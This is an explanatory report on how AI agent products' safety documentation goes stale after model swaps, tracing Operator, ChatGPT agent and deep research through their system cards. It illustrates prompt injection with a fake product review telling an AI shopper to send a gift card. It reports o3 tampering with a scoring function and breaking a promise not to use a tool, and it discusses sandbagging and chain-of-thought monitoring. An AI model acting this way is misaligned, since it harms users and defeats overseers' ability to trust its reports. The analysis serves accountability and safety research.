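# Stale Safety Documentation When an AI Agent Product Changes Its Underlying Model

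## What an agent product is made of and what its system card describes

An agent product is a named service in which an AI model acts for a user through tools such as a web browser, a terminal (a text window where programmers type commands) or connected apps like email. Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, was an early example. It carried out users' typed requests in a browser, clicking and typing much as a person would. OpenAI published a system card for Operator. A system card is a developer's report on the safety testing and safeguards of a model or product. Regulators, researchers and business customers use these reports as evidence of how the model or product behaves.

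An agent product's underlying model is the trained model it runs on at a given time. A developer can replace this model while keeping the product's name, which is called a model swap. The documentation is stale if the developer still presents the system card from launch as current when it no longer describes the running system in some respect that matters. Readers then have test results for a different system from the one they are using.

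Concern about outdated model documentation dates back to the original proposal for model cards. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record, including its version and how it differs from earlier ones. One of their sample cards covered two versions of a classifier for toxic comments. The early version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did much better. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that a card needs updating with each new release.

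### One grocery order

Suppose a user asks Operator to order a week's groceries. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) lists grocery orders among the product's everyday tasks and describes the product in enough detail to trace how it would handle this one.

The user types the request into the interface. The scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model, runs behind the interface. It passes a screenshot of the shop's page to the underlying model, which OpenAI called the Computer-Using Agent and trained on top of its general model GPT-4o. The model picks the next action, such as clicking on a carton of oat milk. The scaffold carries out the click and passes the model a new screenshot to start the next round.

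Some safeguards operate outside that loop. OpenAI blocks certain websites. On sensitive sites such as email services, a "watch mode" pauses the work when the user goes idle or leaves the page. A separate monitor checks the screen for prompt injections, which are pieces of text that someone else has planted in the material a model reads and that the model follows as if they were legitimate instructions. In the grocery case, a prompt injection might be a fake product review that contains instructions for any AI shopper to add a gift card and send it to a stranger.

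At checkout, Operator should stop and ask the user to confirm, because the model can make mistakes. OpenAI ran it without safeguards on 100 typical requests and found 13 errors. Five were hard to undo or possibly severe, including a wrong item in a food delivery.

Operator's confirmation requests appear in the interface but depend on the model, which has to recognise that a step needs the user's consent. In OpenAI's tests over 607 tasks, the model did so 92 percent of the time on average. A developer could instead write the rule into the control code, where it would remain in place if the model changed. A user who sees a confirmation request cannot tell whether the model or the control code triggered it.

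### Which part each figure belongs to

A system card prints all its results side by side, so it is easy to miss that they are results about different things.

Refusal rates depend mostly on the model. OpenAI reported that Operator refused 97 percent of the harmful tasks in a test set written for agents, such as buying illicit goods. If the model is replaced, that figure describes a model the product no longer uses. Even closely related models can score quite differently. On OpenAI's standard test, Operator avoided needless refusals 55 percent of the time and GPT-4o 90 percent, although OpenAI had built Operator's model from GPT-4o. In some newer products, a refusal may not come from the model's own training. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists several Claude models that ship with safety classifiers, automatic filters that can decline a request. A refusal rate measured from outside such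 a product covers the model and filter together.

The prompt-injection monitor is part of the product. On 77 attack attempts from testing sessions, it reached 99 percent recall (the share of attacks it caught) and 90 percent precision (the share of its alarms that were real attacks). These figures could remain roughly accurate after a model change if the monitor stays the same. But the user's protection also depends on how susceptible the model is to attacks, which OpenAI tested separately on 31 scenarios. The model was susceptible in 62 percent of them with no mitigation, 47 percent with warnings in the prompt alone, and 23 percent in its final form. OpenAI's reviewers judged only one of the remaining cases truly concerning, and the monitor caught it. That result applies only to this model with this monitor. OpenAI had also chosen the 31 scenarios because earlier versions of the same model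 were susceptible to them, so a successor with different weaknesses could do well on the test and still be highly susceptible to other attacks.

Dangerous-capability ratings depend on both the model and the tools it is given. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal scheme for grading severe risks, had four categories at the time. For persuasion and cybersecurity, Operator inherited GPT-4o's ratings. For biological and other weapons, and for the model's ability to act autonomously, OpenAI ran new tests with a browser or a full desktop and rated both risks "Low". This was partly because Operator misread text on the screen. It tended to read long strings, such as passwords for online services, off the screenshot instead of copying and pasting them, and it got characters wrong. It created a Bitcoin wallet in 10 percent of attempts, or 30 percent with more detailed prompts, compared with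 86 percent for GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed the errors to the visual input and the cursor. If that diagnosis is right, a developer could raise the same model's capability by giving it a text terminal, without retraining it, and the "Low" ratings would need testing again.

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to an engine, which needs a chassis, wheels and steering to go anywhere. The paper credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that a card for the model alone is insufficient because risk arises in the whole system. It criticises most published system cards for still concentrating on the model and leaving out the filters, caches, data connections and access controls around it. Operator's card does better, because it describes several safeguards outside the model and gives test results for one of them.

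### Snapshots, aliases and notices of change

A reader can tell which model a system card covers only if the card uses a name that always refers to the same model. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, with an identifier that never refers to any other version. An alias is a stable name that the developer can redirect from one snapshot to another.

Aliases and snapshots are hard to tell apart by name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while the similar-looking `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot, because the company dropped dates from its identifiers with that generation. OpenAI's *Changelog* for its API, the connection through which other companies' software calls its models, has four entries between May and August 2026 that call `chat-latest` a snapshot. But it describes the name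 as pointing to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, which makes it an alias.

Agent products also use aliases. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets users choose a model by a short name such as `opus`. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, `opus` selects Opus 5.5 for users who connect directly to Anthropic and Opus 4.6 for those who connect through Microsoft's Foundry cloud service. Two people can therefore run the same product on the same setting with different underlying models. Users can pin a version by giving its full name, with some exceptions. For direct customers who had saved `claude-fable-5` in their user settings, a later release of Claude Code changed the entry to the alias `fable`, which normally selects Fable 5.1, and displayed "(auto-updated)" once at startup.

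Developers publish changes mainly in release notes and system card addenda. Release notes are a dated public list of product changes, usually without safety test results; the `chat-latest` entries are typical. An addendum is a short supplement to an existing system card. It gives new safety results for whatever has changed and relies on the older card for the rest.

### Where changes happen, and which of them are silent

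*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes after release into three layers. Model-layer changes alter the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT without changing its name. The update presumably changed the weights, since a new `chat-latest` version appeared in the API the same day.

System-layer changes alter the system prompts, classifiers, tool access, or the routing that determines which model gets a request, but leave the model's weights unchanged. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model identifier, but warns that safety classifiers, the router and the sampling logic (the rules for choosing each next word) can change under the same identifier, occasionally with small differences in behaviour. Pinning a snapshot therefore fixes the model but not the whole product.

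The surface layer is where users meet the system. It can differ between a chatbot and the API, and the model can change mid-conversation. Anthropic openly switches models when its safeguards block a request to Claude Fable 5 or 5.1. Claude re-runs the request in the same conversation on Opus 5 for biology and chemistry or Opus 4.8 for offensive hacking techniques, so two system cards can apply to one conversation. The checks cover files and web search results as well as the user's own words, so a page the agent reads can trigger a switch. Switching is on by default. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that users can turn it off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

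A silent update can occur at any of these layers. Abraham and Bucknall's main text defines it as a change that materially affects behaviour without corresponding public disclosure, but their scoring definitions count a change as silent unless a disclosure ties it to a specific named version and an effective date. The stricter definition is more useful for matching a card to a product. However, the `chat-latest` entries would count as silent under it because they give a date but no fixed version, even though OpenAI posted them publicly. "Partly documented" describes such cases better, because customers knew that something had changed and when, but not exactly what they had been given.

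### How a card goes stale

In the simplest case, the product runs on a different model from the one the card describes. The card's refusal rates and prompt injection resistance figures then don't apply to the model people are using, and nobody outside the company knows whether the new model does better or worse.

A card can also go stale when the safeguards or tools change but the model doesn't. OpenAI designed Operator's monitor for quick revision, and after one testing session raised its recall from 79 to 99 percent in a single day. Published figures for such components may soon be out of date. These changes may well make the product safer, so a stale card doesn't prove that the product has become less safe. But new tools could also increase risk, since the "Low" ratings rested partly on poor screen-reading, which better tools might improve.

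Readers sometimes cannot use a system card, even when every number in it is accurate, because nothing shows which version it covers. Abraham and Bucknall, who scored nine developers on their disclosure practices, give the example of GPT-5. OpenAI's card reports results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while the API offers a dated snapshot, `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The card does not link either label to that snapshot, so an auditor who queries it cannot establish that it is the system OpenAI tested.

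Safety documentation can go stale even when a company announces a change. On 13 March 2026, OpenAI wrote in its public changelog that it had fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 takes in images. GPT-5.4 can operate a computer from screenshots, but the entry includes no test of whether the model now responds differently to a malicious page. The fix may not have affected safety, but a release note alone can't establish that.

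An addendum does more because it includes new tests. OpenAI published one on the day it changed Operator's model in May 2025. For anything the new tests don't cover, readers have to rely on the older card and assume its results apply to the new model.

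## Operator in 2025: three models and the documents that described them

Operator existed as a separate product for about seven months. OpenAI changed its underlying model once, in May 2025, and in July began moving its functions into a successor called ChatGPT agent, which had its own new model. OpenAI announced both changes and published safety results with each. Operator is therefore a good test of how far a reader can follow a product through model changes when the developer is fairly open about them. A patient reader can follow most of what changed, but has to avoid several tempting comparisons.

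### Two cards and an addendum

The Operator card of 23 January 2025 exists as a web page and a PDF, which are nearly identical except for one section. On 11 March, when OpenAI opened the Operator model to outside developers through its API, it updated the web page with a dated section on the new risks. Developers could rewrite the system message (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request), which made it easier to get round the model's refusals. They could also run the model outside a browser, where an injected instruction might reach the files on someone's computer. OpenAI reported that its existing safeguards helped with these risks, but gave no new safety figures. OpenAI never added this section to the PDF, where it still describes the API release as a plan.

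On 23 May OpenAI (2025) published a five-page addendum announcing that a version of o3, a reasoning model it had released in April, would replace the GPT-4o-based model in Operator. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Operator agent gets o3 upgrade for more precise browser control* and VentureBeat's *OpenAI updates Operator to o3* covered the change.

OpenAI titled the new document an addendum to the o3 and o4-mini system card because the new model came from o3. But someone who wants to know about Operator will probably look for the Operator card first, and that card's web page has no link to the addendum. The addendum refers readers back to the January Operator card for details of the safeguards. Its first link goes to the PDF and its later links go to the web page, so a reader who follows them all ends up with two different editions of that card.

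The addendum's parent document, the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), summarised outside tests whose findings bear directly on an agent but do not appear in the addendum. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1 percent of its task attempts. In 5 of 24 runs of a task that asked for faster code, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring function. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told o3 that it would get administrator rights only if it promised not to use a certain tool. The model promised, then used the tool. These findings could matter to someone deciding whether to give Operator access to their email, but OpenAI did not report whether the Operator version of o3 behaved the same way in a browser.

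OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) followed on 17 July as a full card for a new model in the o3 family. ChatGPT agent combined Operator's browser with the abilities of deep research, OpenAI's tool for writing long research reports. It also had a terminal with limited network access and could connect to apps such as Google Drive.

Which documents a reader needed depended on the service and the date:

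| Service | Period | Underlying model | Documents to read together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator website | January to May 2025 | Operator model built on GPT-4o | Operator card, plus the GPT-4o card for inherited ratings |
| Operator website | May to August 2025 | o3 Operator | Addendum, o3 and o4-mini card, and Operator card for the safeguards |
| `computer-use-preview` in the API | March 2025 to July 2026 | Operator model built on GPT-4o | Operator card in its web edition, plus the GPT-4o card |
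| ChatGPT agent at launch | July 2025 | New model in the o3 family | ChatGPT agent card |

### The API version

When OpenAI changed the model on the Operator website, it left the API version on GPT-4o. From that day the January card was out of date for Operator's users but still current for developers using the API. The card had no label, which misled Operator's users, but marking it "superseded" would have misled developers. A line stating which model each service ran on would have informed both groups.

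According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on 22 April 2026 that it would shut down the old GPT-4o-based model, snapshot `computer-use-preview-2025-03-11`, and its alias `computer-use-preview` on 23 July. The shutdown date was fourteen months after the Operator website stopped using the model. Customers had three months' notice, although OpenAI's policy allows as little as about two weeks for models with "preview" in the name. OpenAI also emailed its list of models being retired, and a developer copied it into *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the company's forum.

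OpenAI recommends `gpt-5.6-terra` as the substitute, as it does for several older general-purpose models. By then the company no longer needed a separate model for operating computers. VPN Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 with native computer use* describes how GPT-5.4 brought the ability into the main API models. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI also added computer use to its Agents API, with a browser that the company hosts.

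The deprecation table matches the API version to its replacement by name but has no safety results. A developer who follows it changes their product's underlying model without learning from the table whether the new model asks for confirmation as often or how it handles a malicious page. The listed replacements can also change. In July 2026, a developer on the forum complained that OpenAI's documentation gave `gpt-5.4-mini` as the replacement for `gpt-4o-search-preview`, another model in the table. The page now gives `gpt-5.6-terra` for that model too, so developers who migrated early may have followed different advice.

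### From GPT-4o to o3

For the addendum, OpenAI repeated several of its January tests on the new model. It called the old model "4o Operator" and the new one "o3 Operator". These are the main results:

| Test | 4o Operator | o3 Operator |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT: resistance to jailbreaks (higher is better) | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Needless refusals (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Asking for confirmation when needed (higher is better) | 92% | 94% |
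| Susceptibility to prompt injection (lower is better) | 23% | 20% |

StrongREJECT is an academic benchmark of common jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The jump from 0.37 to 0.97 on it is the most impressive result in the table but also the least reliable. In January, OpenAI reported a StrongREJECT score of 0.66 for Operator and, in the next column, 0.37 for plain GPT-4o. Someone may have copied the wrong column in May, or OpenAI may have scored the old Operator again by a different method and happened to get 0.37.

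The methods seem to differ. January's score measures safety against the most effective tenth of jailbreak techniques for each prompt. OpenAI describes May's score as the rate at which the model's outputs were not unsafe, and does not mention that restriction. If May's method was more lenient, some of the apparent gain came from the scoring. The new model may well resist jailbreaks better, but the two documents together do not support a gain of 60 points.

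The fall in needless refusals is easier to believe. Over the same period, the refusal rate for harmful agent tasks rose from 97 to 100 percent in two of three categories and stayed at 100 in the third, so the new model apparently got better at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones. The 30 percent figure for the old model was also new. Comparing May's 13 percent instead with the old model's 45 percent on ChatGPT's standard test in January would greatly overstate the improvement.

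The other two changes are small. If the May confirmation test had as many tasks as January's 607, chance alone could easily move the rate by a point either way, so a two-point gain is weak evidence of improvement. The finding that o3 Operator asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in the test is more useful to someone worried about their money. On the 31 injection scenarios, which OpenAI had built around the old model's weaknesses, a three-point difference is about one scenario.

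OpenAI did not change the prompt-injection monitor, which it calls the primary layer of defence, and published no new results for it. In January the monitor had raised 46 false alarms on 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. Those screens came from the GPT-4o-based model's ordinary work. A model that browses differently will show the monitor different screens, although the January figures may still have been roughly right.

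OpenAI either did not repeat some of the January tests for o3 Operator or did not publish the results. The missing results include the count of mistakes on typical tasks and the estimate that confirmations cut the resulting risk by about 90 percent, so the only basic error rate available to readers was the old model's. On mistakes by o3 Operator, OpenAI published only the confirmation rate and a manual review of nine scenarios in which private data might leak. It judged the remaining risk of leaks to be low.

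That may have been a poor substitute. VentureBeat reported that Operator's score on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, rose from 12.3 to 62.2 with the change. A model that much more capable probably makes fewer simple mistakes, but it may also be better at carrying out an attacker's instructions when it does fall for them. The January results can't show which effect is larger.

### ChatGPT agent against both Operators

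In July OpenAI compared ChatGPT agent with both earlier models on a few tests. Two of the tests concern data exfiltration, in which an attacker tries to get the agent to send out private information. In an in-context attack, the information is already in the conversation, while in an active attack the agent must first fetch it, for instance by opening an email.

| Test (higher is better) | 4o Operator | o3 Operator | ChatGPT agent |
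|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resisted in-context exfiltration | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resisted active exfiltration | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

ChatGPT agent beat o3 Operator on the first test and did worse on the other three. On high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, it did worse than even the original GPT-4o-based model. It failed to refuse 11 percent of these tasks, compared with 2 percent for o3 Operator. On active exfiltration, failures rose from a quarter of cases to a third.

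These results don't establish that ChatGPT agent was the less safe product. OpenAI did not say how many cases each test contained, so the gap between 78 and 80 percent may be noise. The injection tests also measured the model without the monitors and restrictions around it. OpenAI limited the terminal to downloading images and certain datasets at launch, and it switched off ChatGPT's memory so that an injected instruction couldn't extract a user's past conversations. But the agent had access to more private data through its connections to other apps, and OpenAI warned that injections could do more damage than in earlier products.

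Still, the newest model was worse than its predecessor at some things that matter a great deal in a browser agent. Readers could learn this only by comparing its scores with those of the older models. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the older scores, although it did not comment on the declines.

In OpenAI's May test of prompt injection, o3 Operator beat 4o Operator by 3 percentage points. In July's tests, it did so by 7 points on irrelevant instructions and by 17 on active exfiltration. A reader of the May addendum would have thought that the model change barely affected prompt injection, when it may have helped considerably. The better evidence came out eight weeks after o3 Operator's launch, in the card for another product.

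### Why the figures are hard to compare

The documents differ most clearly in their confirmation rates. In May OpenAI reported 92 percent for 4o Operator and 94 percent for o3 Operator. In July it reported 90.8 and 92.1 percent for the same two products, and 91.0 percent for ChatGPT agent. Comparing o3 Operator's May figure with ChatGPT agent's July figure gives a drop of three points, but the drop within the July card is about one point.

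OpenAI did not explain why the older figures had changed. It may have revised the tasks or the grading. It may also have updated the models, since OpenAI warned in the o3 card that figures for live models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those published at launch. OpenAI also noted that its July figure for ChatGPT agent was too low, because many of the apparent failures were errors in the evaluation.

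Changes in the test categories also make the models hard to compare. In January OpenAI reported a score of 100 percent for Operator's refusals on "sensitive" personal data. In April it reported o3's results for "highly sensitive" and "extremely sensitive" data, and in May the categories were "semi-restricted" and "restricted". OpenAI said in the addendum that the May results were not comparable with January's, and it left the 4o Operator column blank for both categories. A comparison would have been most useful here, because o3 Operator scored 92 percent on semi-restricted data, its lowest result in that table, while o3 itself scored 100. The published documents don't show whether o3 Operator did worse than 4o Operator.

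OpenAI gave a second reason for leaving the restricted-data result blank. It had created this safety test after Operator's launch and had since rebuilt its infrastructure around o3-based models, so it could no longer run new tests of this kind on 4o Operator. Yet it kept a GPT-4o-based version available to developers for another fourteen months.

The loss was only partial, because the July card includes 4o Operator's results on the injection tests and the high-stakes financial test. OpenAI did not say whether it ran those tests on the old model in July or already had the results. Other rows in the July tables have no Operator figures, and comparing them with similarly named categories in earlier documents can mislead. In May, o3 Operator refused 100 percent of "prohibited financial activities", which January's card defines as trade in regulated goods. In July, ChatGPT agent refused 97 percent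 of "disallowed financial activities", for which the card's example is gambling. OpenAI had also written new policies and revised old ones for ChatGPT agent. The fall from 100 to 97 percent is therefore not evidence of a difference between the models.

One set of refusal tests appears, with some changes, in all three documents. In July, OpenAI announced that it would soon stop publishing results from this set, because its recent models score close to perfect and the results no longer reveal small changes. That is a sound reason to retire a test, but OpenAI compared ChatGPT agent only with o3 on the harder replacement set, so the newer results don't cover either version of Operator.

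OpenAI handled its cybersecurity tests better. It replaced its hacking challenges with a harder set, on which models score roughly 30 to 50 percent lower, and ran o3 and o4-mini on the new set so that readers could compare them with ChatGPT agent. A developer can do this only while it can still run the old models.

### The inherited rating and the precautionary one

The meaning of dangerous-capability ratings changed between January and May. In April, OpenAI released a second version of its Preparedness Framework, which replaced the four categories used in the Operator card with three: biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion and autonomy are no longer categories of their own, so no May rating corresponds to January's "Medium" for persuasion. A rating of "Below High" could correspond to either "Low" or "Medium" under the old scheme.

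OpenAI found that o3 was below the "High" threshold in all three areas. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a severe biological threat. OpenAI wrote in the o3 card that several of its biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of this, and that it expected them to cross the threshold soon.

OpenAI gave o3 Operator the same "Below High" ratings without a full new assessment. It argued that the model was a variant of o3 with minimal additional training and had no built-in access to a terminal or coding environment. It also checked that o3 Operator did worse than o3 on its biology tests. The reasoning was that o3 was below the threshold, so a less capable model would be too.

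This argument is reasonable but limited. OpenAI published no scores from the check and reported no similar check for cybersecurity or self-improvement. It is also unclear whether the biology tests measured the capabilities a browser adds. The tests in the o3 card are sets of questions on subjects such as laboratory protocols and virology. In January, by contrast, OpenAI had tested whether Operator could use biological design tools and order materials online. Operator completed 1 percent of those tasks, again partly because of screen-reading errors. A more capable model might make fewer of these errors, but OpenAI did not report repeating the test on o3 Operator.

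The lack of a terminal is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In January's autonomy tests, the GPT-4o-based Operator registered with a cloud provider and started a powerful remote machine in 60 percent of attempts. Its trouble with screenshots helped keep its autonomy rating at "Low", and a better model might not have that trouble.

Eight weeks after the addendum, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical risk. It called this a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that a series of small improvements could move a model past it even if no single improvement looked decisive.

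The test results were mixed. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, gave ChatGPT agent ten very hard questions that depend on thorough literature searches. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Access to ChatGPT agent had no large effect on how people without a background in biology scored on quizzes about producing dangerous agents. The baseline for o3 also changed between cards. In April its best score on a test of laboratory protocols was 43 percent, just above the median expert's 42, but by July OpenAI had lowered that score after removing more cases where the model might have found the answers online.

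ChatGPT agent also apparently changed partway through SecureBio's testing. It had been working through long chains of searches and code, but began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds. It then scored below o3 on the questions SecureBio was using at the time. OpenAI reported the episode in the card but did not explain the cause. Some results published at launch may therefore describe a configuration that customers never used.

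The "High" rating for ChatGPT agent does not show that the rating for o3 Operator was wrong. ChatGPT agent had a different model and more tools, and SecureBio found that it gained most on tasks that required combining many sources. Because of the "High" rating, OpenAI put all of ChatGPT agent's traffic through two automatic filters, one to detect biology and a second to decide whether an answer was dangerous. On deliberately difficult examples, the second filter caught 84 percent of the dangerous material. The rating that o3 Operator inherited did not require such safeguards, though OpenAI had other protections against biological misuse in place for o3.

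### Operator's closure and its unmarked card

*ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI's release notes of 17 July, announced that Operator's core functions were now part of ChatGPT agent and that OpenAI would retire the separate website "in the coming weeks", but gave no date. *OpenAI Operator*, a copy of Wikipedia's article on the product, puts the shutdown at 31 August 2025. If that is right, o3 Operator ran for 100 days, the last six weeks alongside its successor.

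The web page of the Operator card still has its original date and describes Operator as a research preview. It doesn't mention the change to o3, the launch of ChatGPT agent or the closure of Operator. OpenAI had added a dated section to the page in March when the product changed. A similar note in May, with a link to the addendum, would have taken a few minutes to write. The card went stale in May for users of the Operator website, but developers could still use it as a description of the API version until OpenAI shut that version down in July 2026.

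The ChatGPT agent card has no such notice either, although AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* lists GPT-5.1 among the models later available in the product, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page now says the product is no longer available.

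## Which documents cover the agents running in 2026

Operator's model changes are fairly easy to follow because OpenAI published test results with each one. Changes to OpenAI's later agents are harder to follow because, by autumn 2026, the company was adding models to its main agent every few weeks, usually announcing them in release notes without safety results.

To check any of these products, a reader can start with the model it launched on and the card for that launch, then list each later model with its date and how the developer announced it. The last and most important step is to look for a document that tests each new model with the product's own tools, because a model that ignores malicious instructions in a simulated inbox may still follow them in a live browser.

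Each change then gets a label. "New product card" and "addendum" mean the developer published new tests for the product. "General model card only" means a card covers the model but reports no tests of it in the product. "None found" means a search of OpenAI's release notes, help pages and several system cards, up to late November 2026, found no safety document for the change. A document may still exist, perhaps under a title that few people would connect with the product, as with Operator's addendum.

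| Change | Date | How OpenAI announced it | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research launches on a version of o3 | February 2025 | Launch post | New product card |
| Deep research adds a lighter version on o4-mini | April 2025 | Update to the launch post | General model card only |
| Deep research moves to GPT-5.2 | 10 February 2026 | Post on X | General model card only |
| GPT-5.2 leaves ChatGPT while deep research continues | 12 June 2026 | Retirement notice that doesn't mention deep research | None found |
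| ChatGPT agent launches on a new model in the o3 family | 17 July 2025 | Launch post | New product card |
| ChatGPT agent gets later models, reportedly including GPT-5.1 | After July 2025 | No announcement found | None found |
| ChatGPT Work launches | 9 July 2026 | Launch post and release note | None found |
| Work gets GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models | September to November 2026 | Release notes and help page | None found |
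| Dots launch on GPT-6 Astra | 29 September 2026 | Release note | None found |

### Deep research

OpenAI's deep research, which can search the web for tens of minutes before delivering a report, launched on a version of o3 adapted for browsing and data analysis, according to *Introducing deep research* (2025). OpenAI had not yet released the general o3 model. It published a system card for the original deep research product later the same month.

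That card began to go stale before the model changed. In May 2025 OpenAI let deep research read users' files in GitHub, Dropbox, SharePoint and OneDrive. In June it added Gmail, Outlook and Google Calendar, along with connections that customers could build themselves, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record. An attacker could always use a malicious web page to try to make the agent write a false report. Once the agent could read a user's email, the attacker could use the same page to try to make it leak the email's contents.

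In June 2026, OpenAI acknowledged this risk by giving all logged-in users Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that turns off deep research and is meant to make it harder for prompt injections to extract private data.

The lighter version of deep research, which ran on o4-mini, took over when users reached their limit for the full version. The o3 and o4-mini card described o4-mini in general. In early June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an o4-mini snapshot less than a week after deploying it because its monitoring tools had detected more content flags. The entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* doesn't mention deep research, so readers can't tell whether the agent ran on that snapshot.

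Four days after the rollback, OpenAI launched o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer. It told readers that the full safety details were in the o3 card because the two shared an underlying model. Thinking for longer might still affect safety, but readers knew which document to open. A similar note would have helped deep research's users.

The ChatGPT agent card of July 2025 includes some later figures for the deep research model, on how well it answered expert questions in different languages. OpenAI had made the grading stricter by then. It noted that the deep research model would score about 3 percent lower under the new grading, but left the old figures in the table.

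#### The move to GPT-5.2

On 10 February 2026, OpenAI moved deep research to GPT-5.2. It announced the change on X, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* reported. In its release note of the same day, OpenAI described a new sidebar, editable research plans and the option to restrict a search to chosen websites, but did not mention the new model.

Deep research also seems to have existed in two versions for about six weeks. On 19 March OpenAI gave a week's notice that it would remove a "legacy deep research mode", but did not name the model it ran on. If that mode still used o3, the February 2025 card was out of date for most users but still partly useful to anyone using the old version.

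The GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), came out two months before deep research moved to that model. Its baseline safety tests cover some of what a research agent does, but none covers deep research itself.

Two of these tests concern prompt injection. OpenAI planted malicious instructions in simulated email for one test and in the results of function calls, which are requests that a model sends to other software, for the other. Both versions of GPT-5.2 scored nearly perfectly. However, OpenAI drew the test cases from the same data it used for training. It warned that the results don't show how the model would handle new kinds of attack, which is a serious gap for a product that may read hundreds of pages written by strangers.

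OpenAI tested browsing too, but for accuracy and honesty. With web access, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1 percent in each of five subject areas, including law and finance. In another test, OpenAI gave the model questions that required the web but made every call to the browsing tool return an error, to see whether the model would deceive the user about the failure. Both tests are relevant to a product that writes reports, since readers may not check every citation. But OpenAI based the accuracy test on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and an agent that follows a long plan through someone's files and dozens of websites has more chances to go wrong.

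On 24 April 2026, ten weeks after deep research began using GPT-5.2, OpenAI added a section to this card on whether a monitor can detect bad behaviour by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The section does not mention deep research. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking was, on average, somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5 Thinking. The difference was substantial in tests of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, and OpenAI judged that the missed cases it inspected were genuine failures of monitoring.

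#### After GPT-5.2

Seven weeks later, on 12 June, OpenAI removed GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT. Existing conversations would continue on the corresponding GPT-5.5 model, but OpenAI did not say what would happen to deep research. The product still existed in September, when OpenAI had a help page explaining which connected apps it could use.

Deep research probably moved to GPT-5.5 or something newer, but OpenAI could have kept using GPT-5.2 for it after removing that model from the menu. The release notes don't establish which happened. In a March entry, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.4 Thinking "improves deep web research", but this describes the model's skill at searching and doesn't show that the deep research product used it.

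If the new model was GPT-5.5, readers can at least consult OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). In it, OpenAI cautions that results in its system cards come from offline evaluations unless otherwise noted. Because those results come from a test environment, they don't show how often deep research, with its own prompts and connected apps, behaves the same way for customers.

### ChatGPT agent and its conditions "at launch"

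It is even harder to establish which models ChatGPT agent used later. The AI Agent Index lists GPT-5.1 among them, but OpenAI's November 2025 release note for GPT-5.1 covers only the chat versions. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, so if the agent did run on it, the agent probably changed models again that spring. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent release notes* (2025) record the launch and the extension to business and university customers on 8 August 2025, but neither entry names a model.

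In the July 2025 card, OpenAI described several of the product's safeguards as applying "at launch", including Watch Mode, the limits on the terminal's network access and keeping ChatGPT's memory off. It wrote that it might revisit each of these. Because the agent had no custom developer messages at launch, OpenAI tested only whether users could override the system's own instructions.

A statement about launch conditions stays true, but a reader in 2026 can't learn from it whether memory is on. The card's injection scores would still apply if OpenAI turned memory back on, because they measure the model alone, but a successful attack would then reach more private information.

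Watch Mode apparently remained in use, since OpenAI's help page for the agent still listed it for "certain sites" in September 2026, along with confirmations and monitoring for prompt injection. No notice was found of a change to the restrictions on the terminal's network access or on memory. OpenAI may have kept both until the product ended, or it may have relaxed them without announcing it.

### ChatGPT Work

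OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026. It gathers information across a user's apps and files and produces finished documents, spreadsheets or small websites. It includes technology from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and can work on a project for hours, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026).

Work took over much of what ChatGPT agent did, but the release note for Work's launch doesn't mention the older product, and some users had to figure out the connection themselves. In the forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, one user reported that a link to ChatGPT agent now led to the page for Work. Another complained that Work could open LinkedIn but had to stop when the site asked for a login, whereas the old agent could let the user take over and log in. These details come from users, not OpenAI,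 though the help page now confirms that the agent is gone.

On 25 August, OpenAI began letting Plus and Pro users sign in to some websites through Work's browser. OpenAI said they could then hand over a task and "step away while it keeps working". Its examples included checking the cost of an X-ray on an insurer's website and filling out passport forms. A year earlier, Watch Mode had paused the agent in sensitive accounts when the user stepped away.

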